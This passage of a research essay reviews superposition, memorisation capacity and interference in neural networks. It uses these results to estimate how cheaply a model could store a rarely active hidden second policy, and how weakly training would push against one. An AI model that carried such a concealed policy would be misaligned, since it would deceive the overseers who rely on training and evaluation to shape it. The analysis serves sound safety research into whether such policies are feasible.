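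Elizabeth Gardner found in 1988 how much the best possible continuous weights can store. If half the neurons are active in each pattern, a network holds at most two patterns per neuron, or 2 bits per connection. If only a small fraction p are active, the number of patterns per neuron rises to about 1/(2p ln(1/p)), which has no upper limit as p shrinks. The information meanwhile falls towards 0.72 bits per connection. Tsodyks and Feigelman showed in the same year that a simple learning rule gets the same benefit from sparse patterns. Sparsity can multiply the number of items almost without limit, but it doesn't create information capacity. (Sparsity here means few active neurons per pattern, which isn't the same as a feature that is rarely active, so the parallel with superposition is loose.)

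In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later measured the corresponding figure for language models. They trained hundreds of transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data that included random sequences. Random sequences have no regularities to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise and retained less about each example.

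Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and its own family of transformers, and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how it fitted the line. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both the 3.6 bits and Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

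*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) comes closer to the question of adding something to a finished model, because it studies small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. That is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure excluded partly learned sequences. Adapters on several smaller models learned the general statistics of the largest random dataset but, by this measure, stored none of its sequences within the 16,000 training steps, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that an adapter will store the data in the time available.

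### The price of one more computed feature

These figures allow a rough price for a new AND. Suppose a model already has ten million features and needs a million new ANDs of unrelated pairs. Each takes about 27 bits if the order of the outputs doesn't matter and 45.5 if it does. At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, that comes to between 8 and 57 parameters. A dedicated neuron in a model with a 12,288-dimensional residual stream would take 24,576 weights. So superposition could reduce the price by a factor of several hundred or more, but not to zero. The whole million would take up at most 57 million parameters, or about one in 17,500 of a trillion-parameter model. (The lower bounds don't guarantee that training can find so compact an arrangement, and memorising random data may use parameters differently from computing ANDs, so the real price could be well above this.)

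This makes it doubtful that a rarely active policy burdens a model "beyond parameter count". The number of features that neurons can compute depends on the weights attached to them, so counting both the policy's parameters and the neurons they occupy counts much of the same burden twice. Interference is a separate burden, but mostly on the rare inputs where the policy is active, and any weights the network uses to correct the interference are already part of the parameter count. The parameter burden is harder to avoid because it doesn't shrink as the policy becomes rarer.

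The number of extra parameters needed depends on how much of the policy is new. The 50 extra parameters in Carlsmith's rough estimate would hold between 40 and 180 bits, enough to specify about one to four ANDs when the order of the outputs matters. That could be enough to point the model at a different goal if it already computes everything the goal requires, but substantial new reasoning about when to act would need more parameters unless it also reuses features the model computes for other purposes.

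## How training divides limited space among features in toy models

The results so far concern what a network could store or compute with well-chosen weights. Training has to find those weights, and when a layer is too narrow to represent every feature fully, some features get more space than others. Researchers study this in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. They know every feature in the data and how often it is active, so they can check whether and how the network represents each one.

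### A network with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list x of N feature values into d dimensions and then reconstruct it. The compressed layer is h = Wx, where each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. The output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. Because the same W appears in both steps, the network encodes and decodes each feature along the same direction. Every feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance. Importance represents how much a real network's performance depends on the feature.

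In one experiment, a model had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when all features were active on every input. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first by giving pairs of the less important ones opposite directions, and the most important features were the last to share a dimension.

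The ReLU helps most on inputs with a single active feature, which dominate the loss once features are rare. On these inputs, the ReLU removes any error from negative overlap, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. A negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps, but it slightly weakens the outputs of active features.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to see what happens to a single extra feature. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both from 1 down to 0.01. Each network either ignored the extra feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or dropped the first and gave the extra feature the whole dimension. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

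A short calculation that leaves out the biases gives the boundaries. Dropping the extra feature adds I·p/3 to the expected loss, where I is its importance, because the average square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Dropping the first feature adds p/3. If the two features have opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so sharing adds (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lowest loss when I lies between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p.

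| Frequency (p) | Extra feature ignored if its importance is below | Extra feature gets the dimension to itself if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 199 |

The best arrangement changes abruptly at these boundaries because the loss of one option drops below that of another. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath showing another option, in which two important and frequently active features end up with the same direction. For rare features, though, sharing space is the best choice over a very wide range of importance.

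### Pentagons, and a fifth feature that became too rare

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had. The fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a regular shape: 3/4 for tetrahedrons, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (twisted cubes). Features the network dropped had a fraction of 0. At a given feature frequency, the width of the layer limited how many features the network learned. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, while offering more features made no difference once they far outnumbered the dimensions.

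Five equal features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer to it. Below a certain frequency, the other four formed two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

The model left that feature out, despite its rarity, because overlaps in two dimensions are so large. Wherever a fifth direction of full length points, its squared overlaps with the two nearest of the other four add up to 1. When the rare feature is active alone with value x, those two neighbours wrongly respond, and without biases their squared errors add up to x², the same error as leaving the rare feature out. A shorter direction would reduce the error somewhat, but the neighbours are active far more often than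 the rare feature and would keep triggering its output. In a layer of a thousand dimensions, the typical overlap is only 0.03, and a small bias can filter out most of what one neighbour contributes.

### Capacity and its marginal value

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the fraction of a dimension into a theory of how training allocates space. They call the fraction a feature's capacity and define it as

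C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In an opposite pair of equal length, each feature has 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Whatever the weights, the capacities in a layer add up to at most d.

Trained toy models use nearly all of their available capacity, which equals the number of dimensions, d. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues ran 3,200 experiments with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of feature frequencies. The features' capacities added up to almost exactly d throughout, falling slightly short when features were very rare. Once the total reaches its limit, any capacity for a new feature has to come from the others.

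Scherlis and colleagues work out how a fixed amount of capacity is best divided by comparing features' marginal values. A feature's marginal value is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. If two features share space and one has a higher marginal value, moving a little capacity to it would lower the loss, so the division isn't the best one. At the minimum, then, all features that share space have the same marginal value, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above λ at a capacity of 1, and it gets nothing if its marginal value is below λ even at 0. The argument assumes only that more capacity never hurts and that each possible division can be achieved by some set of directions.

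This is the best support for the contested-space reading. Whenever λ is above zero, all the capacity is already lowering the loss, so giving some to a new feature raises the loss on other features by λ per dimension. But the argument doesn't give the size of λ, which can be low even when a layer is full. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions. It doesn't determine how accurately a later layer can read a feature.

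### The price of feature number 10,001

Scherlis and colleagues also built a toy model simple enough to calculate the price. The network has to compute y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. It has only d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results and a bias. Squaring a sum of several features produces products of different features, x_i x_j, which the correct answer doesn't contain. These products are the interference. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

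(E[x⁴] − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²,

where n_i is the squared length of feature i's direction and E[x⁴] is the average fourth power of a feature's value. The first part is the error from storing features too weakly or not at all, and the second is the interference.

If 10,000 features of importance 1 share 1,000 dimensions, all at full length, then n_i = 1 and the first part of the loss is zero. By the bound behind the Welch inequality, the squared overlaps add up to at least N(N − d)/d, which is 90,000. With 10,001 features the minimum is 90,019. The interference part of the loss is twice this sum, so one more feature raises its minimum by about 38. Of this increase, 20 comes from the old features, each of which loses a hundred-thousandth of a dimension of capacity, and 18 comes from the new feature's own interference.

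Storing the new feature removes an error of E[x⁴] − 1. If a feature has variance 1, is nonzero with probability p, and takes one of two opposite values when nonzero, then E[x⁴] = 1/p.

| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features (k) | 10 | 500 |
| Error removed by storing the new feature | 999 | 19 |
| Interference added | 38 | 38 |
| Importance below which the best network ignores it | 0.02 | 0.54 |

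With 10 features active at a time, the benefit of storing the feature is 26 times the harm. With 500 active, the harm is twice the benefit, so storing the feature at full length increases the loss, even though the layer is equally full in both cases.

In the second case, the best network would still store the new feature. It would shorten the directions of all the features to a squared length of about 0.51, and so read each of them too weakly. The new feature then adds about 14.5 to the loss, against 19 if the network left it out. In this model, a feature as important as the others is worth storing whenever E[x⁴] is above 3, which for these two-valued features means p below one third, but crowding raises the minimum importance a new feature needs. That minimum is 2% of the others' importance in the quiet layer and 54% in the busy one (last row of the table, derived from Scherlis and colleagues'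 formula for the best allocation).

Other toy models divide the space less evenly. *Emergent phases of superposition* trained Elhage and colleagues' network with 10,000 equally important features (N), 50 of them active on average (k). In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one well represented and one ignored, although nothing in the data distinguished them. At widths of about 350 and above, the network represented all 10,000. The paper's theory predicts that this critical width grows in proportion to k log(N/k), so it too depends mostly on how many features are active. The predicted width is twice what one would get by comparing only a feature's own error when stored with its error when dropped, because storing a feature also raises the total error of the others by as much as its own error.

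### What rarity changes

In the quadratic model, every feature has a variance of 1, so a rarer feature takes larger values when active. This hides the effect of rarity alone. Suppose instead that every feature has strength 1 when active, and that a new feature has frequency q while the existing ones have frequency p. Leaving the new feature out adds q(1 − q) to the loss. Storing it at full length adds interference only on inputs where it is active together with another feature. If the existing directions are spread evenly, this interference adds 4qk/d to the loss, whichever way the new direction points. For a rare feature, both losses shrink roughly in proportion to q, and the ratio of the second to the first is about 4k/d.

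The ratio of harm to benefit doesn't depend on how often the new feature is active. A feature active once in a million inputs does a thousandth of the harm of one active once in a thousand, but it also brings a thousandth of the benefit. Whether the best network keeps the feature depends on how many other features in the layer are active at the same time and how important the new feature is when it appears. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the ratio is 0.04 when 10 features are active and 2 when 500 are.

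If the new feature instead shares one dimension with a single partner, as in the earlier example, the ratio is almost exactly the probability that the partner is active when the new feature is. (This follows from the formulas in *Emergent phases of superposition*, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2.)

Interference in a rare feature's output doesn't shrink with q, because other features can set off that output on any input, including the vast majority where the rare feature is absent. To prevent this, the network has to give the output a more negative bias, which weakens the signal when the feature does appear. This effect produces the logarithm in k log(N/k). When the formula is applied to a single feature, the feature's own error relative to its benefit grows roughly with ln(1/q), which is 5.3 for a feature active on one input in 200 and 13.8 for one in a million. Rarity is therefore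 only a mild disadvantage in a wide layer, although it kept a feature from being represented at all in the two-dimensional pentagon. When the features in the larger experiments had unequal frequencies, the rarest were the last to be represented as the layer widened.

If the features of a hidden second policy do nothing to improve the outputs on training inputs, their importance is zero, and the best network gives them no capacity, however rare they are. But removing them would hardly lower the loss, so the gradient toward that optimum is very weak. In the quiet layer above, a useless feature that is active on one input in a million adds 0.00000004 to the loss, about 1/25,000 of what dropping one ordinary feature would add. Features that also serve some ordinary purpose have a benefit of their own, so they don't face even this weak pressure.

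### Features that are active together

The features of a hidden policy would probably be active together. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of such correlations by letting a single random draw decide whether a whole set of features was active. Their networks placed the features in a set at right angles to one another if there was room. With less room, the networks placed them close together, so that they raised one another's outputs instead of lowering them. With even less room, the networks merged two correlated features into one direction and kept only their sum. They placed features that were never active together in opposite directions, where they do the least harm.

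When two correlated sets of three features shared three dimensions, the six features often formed an octahedron. The features within each set were perpendicular to one another, and each pointed in the opposite direction from a feature in the other set. Larger networks showed the same pattern, with superposition across the layer as a whole but almost none within each correlated set.

A rough count suggests why. Suppose M new features of strength 1 are always active together, alongside k others, and that the nonlinear step removes all interference on absent features but none on active ones. If the directions are random, each pair of active features adds 1/d to the squared error of both its members. On the inputs where the set is active, leaving it out costs M, and storing it costs M(2k + M − 1)/d. How often the set is active again makes no difference to the ratio, which is (2k + M − 1)/d. (For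 a single feature this gives 2k/d, half the figure in the quadratic model, which counts interference differently.)

With 10 other active features and 1,000 dimensions, the ratio is 0.12 for a set of 100 and 1.02 for a set of 1,000. Most of the interference in a large set comes from its own members. If their directions are perpendicular, which is possible for up to 1,000 members, the ratio falls to 0.02 in both cases. A set that is active together therefore adds little interference if training finds a suitable arrangement. If the set has more members than the layer has dimensions, some of them must interfere with each other.

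The new set interferes even less with the usual features if the two are never active together. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which so rarely come up together that a model could use the same dimensions for both and distinguish them by context. Elhage and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Cheung and others on storing several independent models in one set of weights, which they regard as superposition between highly correlated sets of features. A second policy that takes over the whole layer on rare inputs would be close to this case. Its activations would barely interfere with the ordinary features, although later layers would need weights that detect which set is active.

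Correlation can also help a network reconstruct a rare feature from the features that appear with it. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too infrequent to get nearly independent directions. The network could barely reconstruct one of these words when it was the only word in the input. In real text, where related words surrounded it, the network recovered more than half of its variance, and context improved the reconstruction for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". Such a feature needs less capacity of its own, but it is harder to recover in an unusual context.

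Correlations in the data also make the arrangement predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the overlaps between features in ten networks trained from different random starting points. The correlation between one network's overlaps and another's was only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but rose to between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations extended across all the inputs. Which features interfere with each other therefore depends largely on the data in more realistic toy models, rather than largely on chance as in the simplest ones.

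### What the toy models leave out

Most of these networks only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained one to perform a computation, using 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. When the features were rare, the network computed more than 20. At intermediate frequencies, the most important features tended to keep their own neurons while others shared. Some shared neurons weighted one feature more heavily than another, and other neurons suppressed the resulting errors. Sharing therefore required extra neurons, which the capacity formula doesn't count.

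In these models, each feature's importance is also fixed in advance, and each error counts separately. In a language model, how much an error matters depends on what later layers do with the feature, as with the ANDs discussed earlier.

Frequencies vary far more in language than in most of these experiments. In one of the main tests in *Emergent phases of superposition*, the most frequent feature was only about six times as frequent as the rarest. The networks also received fresh random data at every step, so even a rare feature eventually appeared many times. A language model trains on a finite text, so a feature that appears once in a billion words may occur too few times for training to settle its direction. The calculations above describe the lowest loss a network could reach, and even small networks often fail to reach it. For some experiments with five neurons, Elhage and colleagues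 trained 1,000 networks and kept the best one.

"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that superposition itself will probably carry over to real networks, but treats the shapes as much less certain to. The pentagons may well be peculiar to the toy model. The trade-off between a feature's benefit and its interference requires only sparse features, a narrow layer and a nonlinear step. How much superposition harms a language model depends on how many features are active at once and how the loss responds to crowding. Neither can be learned from a toy model, because the experimenter chooses both the features and the loss.

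## Experiments that reduce interference in trained networks

If features compete for space, a network should perform better when its features get more room. Adding parameters doesn't test this cleanly, because extra parameters also help in other ways. Researchers have therefore tried to give features more room while keeping the number of weights fixed. They have also tried to find and delete the connections that exist only because of interference.

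### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a small dense network, in which every neuron receives every input, until it had nearly converged, then replaced each neuron with two or four sparser ones.

1. Each new neuron takes over a different share of the old neuron's input weights, so together they have the same input weights as before.
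2. Each new neuron also gets a copy of the old neuron's bias and output weights.
3. The copied output weights raise the parameter count slightly, so Kong and colleagues delete the smallest weights until the number of non-zero weights is back where it started.

The split network and the unsplit original then train for equally long.

In the main task, 32 on/off inputs are divided into eight clauses of four. The network must output yes if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. One neuron can detect a clause by using a threshold that only the full set of four inputs exceeds. But if the same neuron detects two clauses, two active inputs from each raise its sum as much as one complete clause does, causing a false positive. Two sparser neurons, each connected to only one clause's inputs, avoid this error.

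With eight neurons, the dense network reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7%. Splitting the neurons so that the inputs of each clause stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

The clause-based split builds knowledge of the answer into the network, so the last ten points or so of accuracy don't come purely from extra room. The random split is a fairer test. By a simple count, it leaves an average of three or four of the eight clauses without any neuron that receives all four of their inputs, yet accuracy still rose by ten points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to a large reduction in collisions, in which one neuron receives every input of two different clauses. For four-input clauses in a large task, they estimate that randomly splitting every neuron in two leaves about 1/128 as many collisions.

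In separate runs with eight neurons and eight clauses, they also measured each clause's feature capacity. It averaged 0.49 of a dimension in the dense network, 0.87 after clause-based splits and 0.86 after random ones. Clause-based splits were consistently more accurate than random ones despite nearly equal capacity, so greater capacity evidently improves accuracy, but so does grouping the right inputs in the same neuron.

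### Where the gains run out

The benefit of random splits shrinks as the original network gets wider. When Kong and colleagues put a trainable layer in front of the network, the splits added 6.0 points of accuracy at four neurons but only 2.8 at 32. With eight neurons and no trainable layer, the gain grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. They attribute this to even the split network having too few neurons to keep more clauses apart. With the trainable layer, the gain held up better, rising from 5.6 points at eight clauses to 7.4 at 32.

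The same pattern appears in image classification. All inputs in the table below except the clothing images are embeddings from CLIP, a pretrained image model that stayed frozen.

| Task | Neurons before splitting | Dense accuracy | Accuracy after random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (10 types of clothing) | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
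| | 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes, five-layer network) | 6 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| | 16 | 46.9% | 47.0% |

Reducing interference brings almost no gain in the CIFAR-100 classifier once it has 128 neurons. The task stayed the same size while the network grew, so this result doesn't show that large networks in general have spare capacity. When Kong and colleagues increased both together, from 10 neurons and 40 classes to 25 neurons and 100 classes, the gain was 0.8 points at the smallest size and 0.9 at the largest. Crowding seems to depend on how much a network has to represent relative to its width.

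Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with interference. In one experiment, Kong and colleagues trained the image-processing layers together with the classifier. With eight neurons, the dense network stayed at 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing, while a split based on clusters of related inputs reached 42.3%. The dense network failed to train, so splitting may have helped mainly by making training easier.

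A control experiment used the same number of sparse neurons and non-zero weights as the proper split, but chose each neuron's inputs at random, so copies of one neuron could share some inputs and miss others. With eight original neurons on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 57.8% for the dense network, 64.8% for the control and 65.8% for the proper split, so most of the gain came from having more and sparser neurons. With 32 original neurons, however, the control fell slightly below the dense network (76.0% against 76.4%), while the proper split reached 77.1%.

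### Sparse language models

Kong and colleagues tested no transformers. The nearest equivalent is an earlier experiment by Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They trained language models with 1.3 million to 85 million non-zero weights, starting with larger networks and gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. A model with half its weights deleted performed as well as a dense model with 1.6 times as many non-zero weights. At 75% deleted the factor was 2.2, and at 87.5% it was 2.6. Unlike the gains in the image classifiers, these didn't shrink as the models grew. A fitted formula with the same factors at every size also came close to the measured loss of a pruned model with 2.3 billion parameters.

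The contested-space reading would predict this, but there are two other explanations. One, which Frantar and colleagues point out, is that the pattern of zeros also stores information. When training deletes 75% of the weights, the choice of which to keep can hold up to 3.2 bits per remaining weight, almost as much as the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in dense models. The other is that the sparse models were larger for much of their training. *The Journey Matters* (2025) found that a single scaling law fits sparse and dense models if their size is taken as the average number of parameters over training. With Frantar and colleagues' schedule, a model that ends up 75% sparse has on average 2.1 times its final number of weights, close to the 2.2-fold gain. The match is looser at the other two sparsity levels, where the averages are 1.4 and 3.6 times the final number.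 Whatever the cause, a dense model doesn't get as much as possible out of each weight.

Sparsity helps only when it is paired with adding weights elsewhere to replace the ones removed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) held the total number of weights fixed, counting zeros, and found that sparser models were less capable.

Forcing neurons to specialise doesn't automatically lower the loss either. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on children's stories and limited how many neurons per layer could be active at once. With 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight could be active, a model had about the same loss as an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons. The specialised neurons were much easier to interpret, but it took eight times as many of them to do equally well. (Allowing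 only eight active neurons also restricts what a layer can compute, so the factor of eight isn't purely a measure of what sharing saves.)

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, and the imitation had a normalised squared error of 7.8%. Compressing a fixed set of features into an eighth of the neurons therefore caused a visible error, whereas a model free to choose its own features reached the same loss with that many neurons. The researchers didn't measure how the 7.8% error would affect the language model's predictions.

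### Interference weights in a small transformer

Another way to measure interference is through its effects on the connections between features. Two features in different parts of a transformer affect each other through the residual stream. The strength of that effect is the overlap between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. This overlap is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a parameter. If the directions overlap only because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, the resulting connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained a toy model twice from different starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the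 other.

In a toy model, interference weights measurably increase the loss. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the virtual weights of such a model by importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. At the best cut-off, the loss was lower than in the intact model.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They described it in terms of input tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second model that imitates the MLP layer using sparse features. This description has 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters, so training can't set each one independently.

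For example, the largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") raises the score of the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways.

- **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

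The formula for effectiveness shows why a large interference weight can do so little harm. For a weight w that leads to an output token with probability p, effectiveness is half of w² times the average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the activation of the source. If the model already considers the output token very unlikely, p is almost zero and so is the product. Suppose "utions" has a probability of one in a million, and the interference weight has raised its score by 3. Removing that weight would lower the loss on that token by less than a millionth of a nat. (A nat is the unit of loss here. The model's average test loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability.)

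Most virtual weights turn out to matter very little. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights reduces the 4.94 nats that the model gained from training by about 0.2%. The remaining 30% still amounts to 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the number of actual parameters, so this result doesn't show that 70% of the model's capacity is unused. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance got much worse. It is also impossible to delete a single virtual weight from the real transformer, because changing a parameter changes many virtual weights at once.

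In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign, and the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. The total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total help.

That fraction is small, but scaled up from the sample to all 331 million virtual weights, the harm comes to about 0.5 nats per token, or a tenth of the 4.94 nats the model gained from training. This figure is rough because the effects of separate weights don't simply add up. The same calculation puts the total help at 6.1 nats, which is more than the model actually gained. Some of the harm may also reflect unfinished training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. Even so, the estimate suggests that interference does considerable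 harm in total in a small language model, although nearly every individual connection does almost none.

As in the toy models, a rarer feature has proportionally less effect through each of its connections to the output, because s is zero whenever the feature is absent. The effectiveness formula doesn't limit interference in the other direction, where common features wrongly activate the rare one.

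### Overlap under attack

How much harm overlap does also depends on which inputs a network has to handle. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training toy models on adversarial inputs reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied which features such models drop, using 100 features in 20 dimensions. When each feature was active on 10% to 22% of inputs, adversarial training made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, and the dropped features tended to have more harmful overlaps. When each was active on 2% of inputs or fewer, both kinds of network kept all 100, and Elimadi describes the harm from interference as negligible.

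The crowded cases had 10 to 22 features active at once in 20 dimensions, and the uncrowded cases had two or fewer. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which the harm depended on the number of active features relative to the number of dimensions. The comparison of overlaps is less reliable than the counts of dropped features, because the formula as printed compares the layer's dimensions with one another instead of its features.

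In a second experiment, 70 of the 100 features were thirty times weaker than the rest. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two lowest frequencies tested. But the attacks were several times stronger than a weak feature at full strength, so they could have overwhelmed the weak features even if no features overlapped.

An attacker can exploit overlap itself. In the toy models of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the layer was wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. At a fixed width, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of features grew. Interference that is rare enough to ignore on ordinary inputs can therefore still cause errors on inputs chosen to trigger it, and training penalises that interference only if such inputs occur during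 training.

### From small models to frontier ones

Toy models are likely to exaggerate the interference between any two features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how much the value of one activation coordinate reveals about another. In a toy model with a five-dimensional layer, the figure was at least ten times as high as in real transformers, and it fell most of the way to their level when the layer had 20 dimensions. Turner and colleagues' model is also narrow by current standards. Random directions typically overlap by 1/16 in 256 dimensions and by about 1/111 in 12,288 dimensions, so the variance of the interference from each active feature is 48 times smaller in the wider layer. A model's total interference also depends on how many features are active at once, which none of these experiments measured.

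Larger models may also use their added capacity to represent more features. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use the way loss falls with model size to argue that a larger model learns parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training. If so, a frontier model is more like Kong and colleagues' classifiers whose number of classes grew with their width than like the ones that grew wider while the task stayed fixed. Its features could then be packed about as tightly as a small model's, but the features sharing the last of the capacity would be rarer.

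Repeating Turner and colleagues' measurements on a frontier model isn't practical. Calculating helpfulness for every weight took too much compute even in a one-layer model, and ten million features would have a hundred trillion possible pairwise connections. Other scores need less compute, but they estimate the size of a connection's effect, not whether it raises or lowers the loss.

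## Measurements of crowding in language models

An easier way to look for crowding in large models is to compare models of different widths. If interference raises the loss, wider models should have a lower loss, and the theory predicts how much lower. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore worked out that prediction with a toy model and tested it on four families of language models.

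### Weak and strong superposition

The toy model closely follows Elhage and colleagues' model, but each feature has its own frequency and takes a random value between 0 and 2 when active. Liu, Liu and Gore added weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, so the network loses its rarer features. A reversed version pushes every feature's direction towards length 1, so the network stores them all.

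Under *weak superposition*, a network of width d represents roughly the d most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is then the summed frequency of the ignored features times 4/3, the average square of a random value between 0 and 2. How fast the loss falls with width depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, and there are far more features than dimensions, the loss should fall as 1/d^0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

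Under *strong superposition*, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between features. In such networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or linearly. At equal width, the networks with strong superposition also had the lower loss.

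The reason for the 1/d is geometric. When far more than d directions share d dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/d, close to the Welch bound. Suppose a single feature is active. Every other output receives a contribution of order 1/√d, and a negative bias of about the same size cancels most of these. But the bias also makes the active feature's own output too low by an amount of order 1/√d. Both the leftover interference and this shortfall have squares of order 1/d, and so does the loss. (The argument gives only the scaling, since Liu, Liu and Gore couldn't solve for the best weights and biases.)

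### The price of one more feature

The same experiments varied how many features were active at once. With 1,000 features in 63 dimensions, Liu, Liu and Gore raised the average number of active features, k, from 1 to about 7.5, and the loss rose roughly in proportion. Together with the effect of width, this gives

loss ≈ c · k / d,

where c depends on the data and on the degree of superposition. The price of a new feature follows from this formula. A new feature of frequency p raises k by p, and so raises the loss by about c · p/d. Leaving the feature out instead would cost 4p/3.

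As in the earlier toy models, both costs are proportional to p, so the choice between storing a feature and leaving it out depends on the layer's width rather than on how rare the feature is. For a feature active on one input in a million and a layer of 12,288 dimensions, leaving it out costs about 16,000 times as much as storing it if c is 1, and about 1,600 times as much if c is 10.

The formula partly supports each reading. A single rare feature increases this part of the loss by a minute amount that shrinks as layers get wider, as the nearly-free reading requires. But the increase is never zero, and increases accumulate as the contested-space reading requires, since a set of features that raises k by 1% also raises this part of the loss by 1%.

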